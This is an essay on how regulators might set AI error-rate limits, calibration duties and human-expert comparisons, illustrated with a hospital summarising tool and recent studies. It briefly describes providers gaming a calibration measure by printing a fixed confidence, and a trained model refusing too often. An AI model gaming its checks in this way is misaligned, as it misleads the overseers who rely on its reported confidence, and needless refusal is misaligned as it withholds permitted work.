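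The loss can be much greater. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) show that, with a target of 90%, the original method deletes nearly all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Across a set of medical questions, it kept 24% of claims on average. Learning a better combination of scores raised this to 39%. They also developed a version that aims to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims and reports a lower probability that the answer is free of error, usually between 50% and 85%.

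Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, use three language models to score each claim and set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. They compared their method with the two earlier ones on medical questions. The share of claims that each method kept was:

| Method | 80% of answers error-free | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
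| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |

The original method does far worse here than in its inventors' test, so how much is lost depends heavily on the questions and the scores. The answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a current model that makes fewer errors would probably lose less. The hospital tool would lose nothing with a target of 90%, because 92% of its summaries have no errors.

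Better scoring does not remove the trade-off between reliability and content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave models the reference texts they needed and still found that strict targets left many answers empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as free of error, so they also reported how many answers had any content left. In a result that helps providers, small models that only check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the method to answers that draw on several rounds of search and describes the same trade-off.

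Deleting a claim can also leave the claims around it unsupported. If the software deletes "she is allergic to penicillin" but keeps "she therefore received clarithromycin", the text no longer explains why she received clarithromycin. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses such cases by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

Conformal methods also require someone to define what counts as an error. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if its support reaches a level fixed in advance for the task. A provider that chose a low level could keep more claims and still report that it had met its target.

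In a hospital, deleting a claim that might be false may be the wrong remedy, because the omission can be dangerous. If the tool's claim about an allergy is uncertain, the software could instead mark it as doubtful and prompt the doctor to check the record. A law that sets a maximum error rate should therefore also list the content that the software may not delete.

### Setting the number by use and harm

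Levy and Perl take aviation as their model. Aircraft engineers assess how critical each function is and set an acceptable failure rate for it. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation.

A health ministry could derive a limit for medical summaries in a similar way, starting from the number of injuries it would tolerate:

$$\text{limit} = \frac{\text{tolerable injuries per year}}{\text{summaries per year} \times \text{chance that a severe error injures someone}}$$

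Suppose hospitals use the tool for a million summaries a year. At its current rate of 0.5%, it would make 5,000 severe errors. Two in five severe errors injure a patient, so these would cause 2,000 injuries. If the ministry would tolerate only 20 injuries a year, the limit is 20 / (1,000,000 × 0.4), or one severe error in 20,000 summaries. To prove that the tool meets this limit, the provider would need about 60,000 summaries without a severe error.

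The limit depends on how people use the tool as well as on what it writes. Doctors notice three of every five severe errors in time. If the tool sent its summaries straight to patients, they might notice none of these errors. Every severe error could then cause an injury, and the limit would have to fall to one in 50,000.

The ministry should apply the formula to all providers together. If it gave each provider its own allowance of 20 injuries, a small company writing 10,000 summaries a year could make severe errors in 0.5% of them, and its patients would face 100 times the risk.

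Limits can also differ between types of claim. The packaging directive allows a 50 g package to be 9% short but a 10 kg package only 1.5%, because small quantities are harder to fill exactly. For medical summaries, the harm an error could cause is a better reason to vary the limit. A rule might allow one wrong drug dose in 10,000 but one wrong appointment date in 100. Each limit needs its own sample, so a regulator would have to set only a few.

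A maximum error rate that no current system can meet is in effect a ban. If a general chatbot answers questions about obscure people from memory, a 1% limit would leave its provider little choice but to make it decline nearly all such questions. A legislature may want that result, but it should choose it deliberately.

Nobody can directly test whether a system meets a very low error limit. Showing that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation authorities instead rely heavily on a strict and traceable development process. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a fault in software certified this way. So even a regime with exact numbers depends partly on a duty of effort for the rarest and worst errors.

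### When usage shifts

A test result applies only to the mix of uses in the sample. Suppose 90% of the records in the hospital test were short and 10% were long. The tool made severe errors in 0.2% of summaries of short records and 3.2% of summaries of long ones, which gives the overall rate of 0.5%:

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 3.2\% = 0.5\%$$

The hospital then starts using the tool on its geriatric wards, and half of the records are now long. The overall error rate rises to 1.7%, above a limit of 1%, although the provider has not changed the code.

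Conformal guarantees fail in the same way, because the new summaries no longer resemble the graded ones. Noh and colleagues set their cut-offs mainly on easy medical questions and then tested them on harder ones. With a target of 90%, only 82% to 88% of answers were free of error, depending on the group of questions. When they reweighted the easy questions to resemble the hard ones, between 89% and 94% of answers were free of error. But in the group with a medium risk of false claims, the method then kept only 27% of claims, down from 55%.

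When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in answers with plausible falsehoods, the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the graded examples restored that share but left many more answers empty. A provider would also have to know in advance how common such falsehoods would be.

A contract can deal with some shifts by stating the mix of uses that the limit assumes. The hospital tool's error rate stays below 1% if long records make up no more than about 27% of the total. The hospital could promise to tell the provider before it exceeds that share, and the provider could promise to retest the tool.

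A regulator could instead set a limit for each important group of records. With a separate limit of 1% for long records, the tool would probably have failed testing before it reached the geriatric wards. The provider would need at least 300 summaries without errors for each group, or at least 1,500 for five groups. Someone would also have to identify the right groups in advance, but a hospital may learn only from the tool's errors that it handles scanned handwriting worse than typed notes.

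## Requiring stated confidence to match accuracy

Under a maximum error rate, a false claim counts the same whether the system stated it as fact or warned that it might be wrong. A duty of calibration would instead let a system be wrong only as often as its stated confidence implies, so up to one in five of the claims it makes at 80% confidence could be false.

Suppose the hospital tool states its confidence in each of its 20,000 claims. It gives 99.9% for 19,600 of them, of which 20 are false, and 80% for the other 400, of which 80 are false. Both figures match the tool's accuracy, so it would meet the requirement. A doctor who checked only the 400 doubtful claims, fewer than one for every two summaries, would find 80 of the 100 errors.

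An AI system can meet this duty despite Kalai and Vempala's bound, because when it cannot determine a person's birthday, it can still state low confidence in its guess or decline to guess.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of the match. An examiner sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

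$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a system gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 90%, of which 80% are right, and another 400 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

The Brier score works on single answers. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

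$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

An answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

A law that limited only calibration error would not require a system to show which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose System A states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. System B states 95% confidence in half of its answers and 45% in the rest, and is right at those rates. Both systems would comply, because neither has any calibration error.

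| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1475 |

System A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. System B scores 0.0475 on its confident answers and 0.2475 on its doubtful ones, which average 0.1475. In 200 answers, each system makes 60 errors. A user of B who checks the 100 doubtful answers will find 55 of its 60 errors, while a user of A has no reason to check one answer rather than another. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone plan for a particular day.

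The Brier score also rewards candour. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the system gives $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only if $q$ equals $p$, so a system does best by stating its real estimate. But the first term depends on how hard the questions are, so a limit on the Brier score alone would be a poor rule too. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 80% confidence scores 0.07, less than half of B's score, although its confidence is 15 percentage points too low. A regulator would need to limit the calibration error and compare Brier scores on the same questions.

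Calibration error can also penalize honest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with events whose true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster gives a slightly different number each time, so each forecast forms its own group. The event in that group either happened or didn't, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least a third. A forecaster who gives 50% every time has an error close to zero. Grouping forecasts into wider ranges reduces this advantage, but some reward for vagueness remains. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that when forecasts come one after another, a forecaster can even reach exactly zero error by misreporting later chances to offset earlier bad luck.

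Hartline and colleagues propose a measure without this defect. It splits the forecasts in two at each possible cut-off, squares the total gap on each side and averages the results over all cut-offs. Giving the true chances minimises the expected error. The measure still would not distinguish B from A, so the regulator would need the Brier score as well.

### Answering only above a set confidence

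Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule in 2025 that needs no stated percentages. Each test question comes with an instruction to answer only if the system is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper misprints the second of these as 2.)

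If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3. The system should therefore abstain, which scores zero. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the same rule with $t$ at zero, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

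Choosing $t$ requires a judgement about harm. Demir's ratio $k$, which counts a wrong citation as $k$ times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, gives the same rule with $t = k/(k+1)$. Setting a target of 90% therefore means judging a false answer to be nine times as harmful as needlessly withholding a true one.

With a target of 99%, each false claim costs the hospital tool 99 points. If it states all 20,000 claims, it scores 19,900 − 9,900, or 10,000. If it withholds the 400 doubtful ones, it loses 320 true claims but also 80 false ones, and its score rises to 17,600. (Withholding could mean sending the doctor to the relevant page of the record.)

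Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence target. Without a stated target, a system that answers more often does better when the penalty for wrong answers is low, one that abstains more often does better when it is high, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. For example, in Anthropic's September 2026 tests on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. A heavier penalty would have widened the gap, and a lighter one could have reversed it. When the target is stated, a single system can do best at every level by adjusting its answers to the target.

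Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the application and the user. A regulator of one kind of medical software has an easier task than the designer of a general test, because the regulator has fewer applications and users to consider.

An examiner can check this behaviour, called behavioural calibration, by varying the confidence target $t$. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions at a target of 75% and 400 of them at 90%. The 200 answers it gave only at the lower target should be right between 75% and 90% of the time. If only half of them are right, the system is overconfident. Counting abstentions alone would not reveal this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore combines a range of targets with a separate check of calibration, and recommends different targets for different subjects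 and levels of risk.

Current models are bad at following such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be between 0.1 and 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models still answered almost every question when the penalty was 10 points or more. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference. When the researchers instead applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, all ten lost fewer points, though still more than a system that always abstained. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that did not affect their decisions about whether to answer.

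Models can show some caution without being given a confidence target. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given no target, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, estimated from its internal probabilities, was about 77%. The difficulty seems to be changing that level on request, and training on the rule does not necessarily help. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three training methods. The most direct one rewarded a model by the rule at random targets, but the resulting model refused too often even at a target of zero and did not adapt properly as the target rose. A provider that trained on the rule would still have to prove that its product follows it.

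### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

When someone asks current models to give their confidence as a percentage, the results range from good to useless. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. Some required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

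Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access. Random guessing among four options at 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was newer than several models that beat it, so a regulator couldn't assume that a provider's next version would be better calibrated than the current one.

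*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to the hospital tool's work. Models from six companies answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, Claude's answers with at least 90% confidence were right 88.9% of the time, at an average confidence of 93.5%. Its confidence matched its accuracy less well just below 90%. Answers with confidence of around 86% were right 65% of the time, though there were only 46 of them across both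 versions of the test.

In the version with irrelevant documents, the six models gave at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. Sánchez then found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as a date written another way. Under a provisional rescoring, the 72% fell to about 50%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of nearly 16 points may also be overstated. Anyone enforcing a calibration duty would face the same problem, because a model looks overconfident when a grader marks its right answers wrong.

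GPT-5.6 Sol's provider could remove the whole gap by printing "83%" beside every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that giving the overall accuracy every time produces a calibration error of zero. But this would turn the model into System A. Users still could not tell which answers to check, so the Brier score would fall only from about 0.17 to 0.14.

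On very hard questions, a model's confidence can be far too high and still be informative. Wang and colleagues measured calibration errors of 47 to 85 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, an extreme case because its makers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model estimated its chance of resolving these at 62% on average, and it resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving 50% every time.

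Yet the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70, so its estimates were useful for choosing which problem to try first. Part of its overconfidence probably comes from the study's design, because a model that lists the problems it rates most highly will tend to list those it has overrated. It is also harder for a model to forecast its own future work than to judge a finished answer.

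Providers could probably match stated confidence to accuracy better than they do now. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of the models it examined contains a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence they express. Reading the estimate and adjusting the stated confidence to match it cut the calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure about in a "surprising number of cases". Under a duty of calibration, a finding like that in a provider's own files could be used as evidence against the provider.

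### Confidence in longer answers

Readers can't use a single confidence percentage for a whole page to decide which sentences to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to score every claim separately. A model splits the answer into claims, a second model or a search checks each one, and the software turns the result into a score. The software then rescales the scores using claims already known to be true or false, so that about 15% of the claims scored 0.85 should be wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the model that writes the answer to estimate the chance that each claim is right, and filters out claims with low estimates.

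A page can be unreliable even if the confidence stated for each claim is accurate. If each of 20 claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that a single cut-off, calculated from the pooled claims of many answers, slightly raised the share of supported claims, but every answer still had at least one unsupported claim. A contract should therefore specify whether "95% confidence" applies to each claim or to the entire summary.

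Most answers use only words, not percentages. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined what two experimental systems, based on the open models Qwen and Llama, wrote from memory when they also had documents to consult. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Wording | Qwen system | Llama system |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% (626) | 70.9% (1,025) |
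| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% (120) | 51.2% (484) |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% (99) | 30.0% (237) |
| No such words | 58.7% (1,758) | 61.1% (712) |

The words are in the right order, but each overstates how accurate the answers were. Answers called "likely" should be right more than half the time, and the Qwen system's were not. The last row shows the bigger problem. Two thirds of the system's answers had no hedge, and more than 40% of those were wrong. A duty that covered only expressions of confidence would miss most of the overconfidence here, because a plain statement implies that the speaker is sure.

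### What readers take the words to mean

To judge wording, a regulator has to know how people read it. People read "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). They take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. "Possible penicillin allergy" may therefore sound more probable to a doctor than "possible hay fever", even if an AI tool assigned both the same probability.

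In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They put "possible" at about 51%, against 37% in the human benchmark, and gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other expressions, including "unlikely". If a model uses "unlikely" to mean the probability it assigns to the word, a patient who reads the word as most people do will infer a smaller risk than the model estimated.

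A model may not use a word the way it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions and used them to convert two models' hedges into confidence scores on several tests. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight cases, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues got better results when they learned separate scores for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used a given word.

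The provider could try to comply by publishing a glossary stating that its tool's "probably" means 80%, but it would have to test the glossary on the documents that the tool actually summarises. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated 13 models' confidence in each sentence from how often repeated answers to the same question contradicted it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge word. Within one set of questions, a word's average was typically 8 to 16 percentage points away from the model's confidence in new sentences with that word. On other sets of questions, it was 12 to 29 points away. A glossary based on general knowledge questions could therefore be badly wrong for discharge summaries.

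Readers may miss even an accurate hedge. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates matched the model's accuracy much less well than its internal confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the model too much. In related research, Petridis and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answers were better. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people trust confidently worded answers too much in several languages. These results support judging a text by how confident it makes its readers, whatever the model's internal state.

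### Writing the duty for ordinary prose

The simplest rule would require a percentage after every claim. This is tolerable in a table of test results but absurd in prose, as in an example from Kalai and colleagues: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A provider could instead store the percentages in the software and show them only when a doctor selects a claim. An examiner could then test the exact figures, but would also need to test the wording, because doctors in a hurry would see only the prose.

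A regulator could set standard meanings for the words AI systems use to express confidence. Petridis and colleagues note that people interpret expressions such as "very likely", "likely" and "unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work, though "possible" is an exception. The rule would have to include the scale, because professions define the same words differently. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for chances of 55% to 80%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for anything above 66%.

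For the hospital tool, the rule might require at least 99.5% of unhedged claims and at least 75% of claims with "probably" to be correct, and ban other hedges. An examiner would sort the claims by wording and check a sample of each kind against the records. On a simple count, the tool would pass, with 99.9% of its unhedged claims and 80% of its "probably" claims correct.

Two levels of confidence and a list of banned words cannot work for a general chatbot. An examiner would need one group of graders to judge how sure each sentence sounds, without knowing whether it is true, and another to check the facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) automates the first job with several language models, which averages out their individual quirks. The method gives the models human ratings of hedge words as a guide and instructs them to score only the wording, without using any knowledge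 of the subject. Disputes over tone would still be common. The test with varying targets has an advantage here because its graders only have to recognise answers, abstentions and errors.

Testing requires a large enough sample of claims at each level of confidence. If a tool's "probably" claims are right exactly 80% of the time, the accuracy in a sample of 100 will typically differ from 80% by about three points by chance. The tool would therefore fail more often than not under a rule that allowed a gap of only two points. The hospital tool hedges one claim in 50, so a random sample would need about 5,000 claims to include 100 hedged ones, and searching the summaries for the word "probably" would take much less work.

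The examiner should also look for errors that cancel out. Suppose 300 of the tool's 400 doubtful claims come from short records and 270 of those are right, while 100 come from long records and only 50 of those are right. Together, 320 of 400 are right, which is exactly the 80% promised for "probably". But on the geriatric ward, where records are long, a doctor who trusted the word would be wrong half the time. Separate limits for each group would expose this, as they would under a maximum error rate.

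A rule can reasonably treat only overconfidence as a breach, since too much doubt mainly wastes a doctor's time. But it must also limit how many claims a tool may hedge, or a provider could escape penalties by hedging everything.

A duty of calibration does little for an injured patient. If one of the 80 false claims marked "probably" leads to the wrong injection, that error alone does not prove a breach, because the duty allows for errors at that level of confidence. The word "probably" also protects her only if her doctor acts on it. For doses and allergies, a regulator would therefore probably want to keep a maximum error rate as well.

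## Comparing the system with human experts

A regulator that wants to limit errors about doses needs a maximum error rate, and it could base that rate on the doctors who would otherwise write the summaries. The provider would then have to show that its tool is wrong no more often than a competent professional doing the same task. This rule would allow some errors, since competent people make them too, and it would allow more on harder work, such as reading handwritten notes, if doctors also misread them.

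### From negligence law to an error rate

English courts already judge professionals against their peers. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* adds that, since the *Bolitho* case of the 1990s, this opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A practice can therefore be negligent even if it is common in the profession.

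A team of barristers applied these principles to AI in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but few AI cases have reached them. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to its expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that professionals must use reasonable skill and care when they use AI, and that an NHS trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming the developer of a defective tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies to clinical negligence.

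All this concerns the doctor and the hospital. The standard that the machine's own work must meet is less clear. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, asks whether courts should judge an AI agent's legal work by the standard of a reasonably competent human solicitor or by some other test.

A statute could choose the human standard, but it would have to change it. *Bolam* concerns conduct in a single case, so a careful doctor who misreads a smudged dose is not negligent. A statistical comparison would still count her misreading as an error in the human baseline, which is the error rate of qualified people doing the same task under comparable conditions. The tool's misreadings would count towards its own error rate. The statute would therefore impose a duty of result, even though it takes its standard from a duty of effort.

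### Which people, under which conditions

Suppose doctors at one hospital make a major error, one that could affect diagnosis or treatment, in 4% of their summaries on average. The best doctor's rate is 2% and the worst's is 7%, and the profession regards all of them as competent. A rule that followed *Bolam* would allow the tool a 7% error rate. But patients today are spread across all these doctors, so replacing them all with a 7% tool would raise major errors by three quarters, even though nobody had been negligent. The average is therefore the better standard if the aim is to keep patients as safe as they are now.

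Studies differ in the human performance they use for comparison. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a comparison of legal research tools from October 2025, used the work of "the average lawyer". *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, used the best attempt on each task from at least two experts, whom the researchers had paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Taking the best result selects for luck as well as skill. If two doctors each have a true error rate of 4% and write 100 summaries each, the lower of their two error counts will average about 2.9, rather than 4.

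The conditions experts work under matter as much as who the experts are. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that emergency doctors are interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour. The study compared AI summaries with sentences that doctors had written during real shifts. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether the tool would improve its records, but it doesn't show that the AI would outperform a doctor working without interruptions. The AI and the doctor should also work from the same information. A doctor has usually spoken with the patient, and a grader who sees only the file may mark a true detail from that conversation as unsupported.

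Graders should not know whether an expert or an AI system wrote an answer. Vals AI removed identifying details and had at least two evaluators score each answer. Writing style can still reveal the author, however. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers listed an absence of errors as one feature of the summaries they suspected AI had written. Golchini and colleagues gave their model a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because inconsistent abbreviations might have revealed which text it wrote.

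The rule must also specify whether the tool works alone. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, graded unedited drafts from a tool whose drafts doctors must review and edit in normal use. Editing should remove some errors, but a doctor using a tool doesn't necessarily outperform either alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians six cases each and let them use GPT-5.4 on two. Access improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone, because they often left out the AI's good recommendations.

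For the hospital tool, a regulator should compare the summaries that doctors sign, since those are what the next doctor reads. Testing the raw drafts would also be wise, because some doctors will sign them without reading them.

### The non-inferiority test

Drug regulators have long used a test for showing that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. They fix a margin, which is the largest disadvantage they would accept, and the manufacturer must show that the true disadvantage is smaller. The same test works for error rates. If graders check $n$ cases by each side and find error rates of $p_A$ for the AI and $p_H$ for the humans, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is roughly

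$$(p_A-p_H)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{n}}$$

Suppose graders check 500 summaries by doctors and 500 by the hospital tool, on different patients. They find major errors in 20 of the doctors' summaries (4%) and 15 of the tool's (3%), and the regulator allows a margin of 2 percentage points. The observed difference is −1 point and its standard error is about 1.16 points, so the upper bound is −1 + 1.645 × 1.16, or about +0.9 points. This is below the 2-point margin, so the tool passes.

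The provider still couldn't advertise the tool as more accurate than doctors, because the data don't rule out that it is slightly worse. The tool would have needed to make ten errors or fewer to show that it was better. If it had made 20, as many as the doctors, the upper bound would have been 2.04 points and it would have failed.

A tool that is as good as the doctors fails this test about half the time with 500 cases on each side. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need almost 1,200 cases on each side, or about 19,000 if the margin were half a point. Testing the tool and the doctors on the same patients can help. If they had been given the same 500 records and had both erred on five of them, the upper bound in the example would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6 points.

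The margin is the easiest place to hide a lenient rule. On a baseline of 4%, a margin of two percentage points lets the tool produce up to 20,000 more summaries with a major error per million, half as many again. A legislature might accept this if the tool frees doctors to see more patients, but it should have to give that reason.

### What recent comparisons found

The closest study to the hospital example is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). For each of 100 hospital stays, hospital doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, checked two summaries against the patient's notes, one written by a physician and one by GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which.

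| Errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, but most of the gap comes from omissions. It made 1.16 false or unsupported statements per summary, and the physicians made 0.96. The physicians "hallucinated" at least as often as the model, perhaps because they knew things that nobody had written down. Reviewers considered the average error about equally harmful whether the model or a physician made it.

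Mehri and colleagues took 292 discharge summaries by doctors at a Dutch hospital and had GPT-4o write its own version of each. Two clinicians rated every summary blind. Both said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. If the formula above is applied to trust instead of errors, the gap is about 10 points, with a lower bound of about 6, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with any margin a hospital is likely to accept. The AI's summaries also scored lower on completeness. The ratings for correctness did not differ significantly, but that is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test, because a study that is too small can also find no significant difference.

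Golchini and colleagues got the opposite result on a shorter task. For 99 emergency visits, physicians rated one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o at 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and those by the treating doctors at 3.40. Only one physician rated the summaries for each visit, and the ratings don't measure error rates, so a regulator couldn't use these figures directly.

In law, Vals AI put 200 research questions to experienced lawyers and four AI products. The lawyers could use any tool except generative AI. They scored 69% overall, on a measure that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, while the products scored between 74% and 78% and also beat the lawyers on accuracy. But fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points for brevity, since a short answer can omit something in the reference answer without saying anything false. The sample of products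 also favours AI, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones would probably do better. The human results are less likely to become outdated. Trained physicians writing about their own patients averaged nearly two errors per discharge summary, so a law requiring error-free summaries from an AI system would hold it to a higher standard than these physicians met.

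### One error, repeated for everyone

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms her own patients, while a tool used across a country can harm everyone who takes the drug. Suppose 1,000 patients ask the same question. If each sees a different doctor and the doctors err independently 4% of the time, about 40 patients get a wrong answer. A system that is wrong on 3% of questions, and answers each one the same way every time, will mislead either none of the 1,000 or all of them. It does less damage on average over many questions, but each error can affect many patients.

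A test on 500 cases may easily miss such a batch. Suppose the hospital tool always misreads one laboratory's report format, which appears in one record in 1,000. A random sample of 500 records has a 61% chance of containing no reports in that format. If hospitals then use the tool for a million summaries a year, it will make the same mistake about 1,000 times each year.

Using several systems gives limited protection against error because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82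 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The problem is worse with copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

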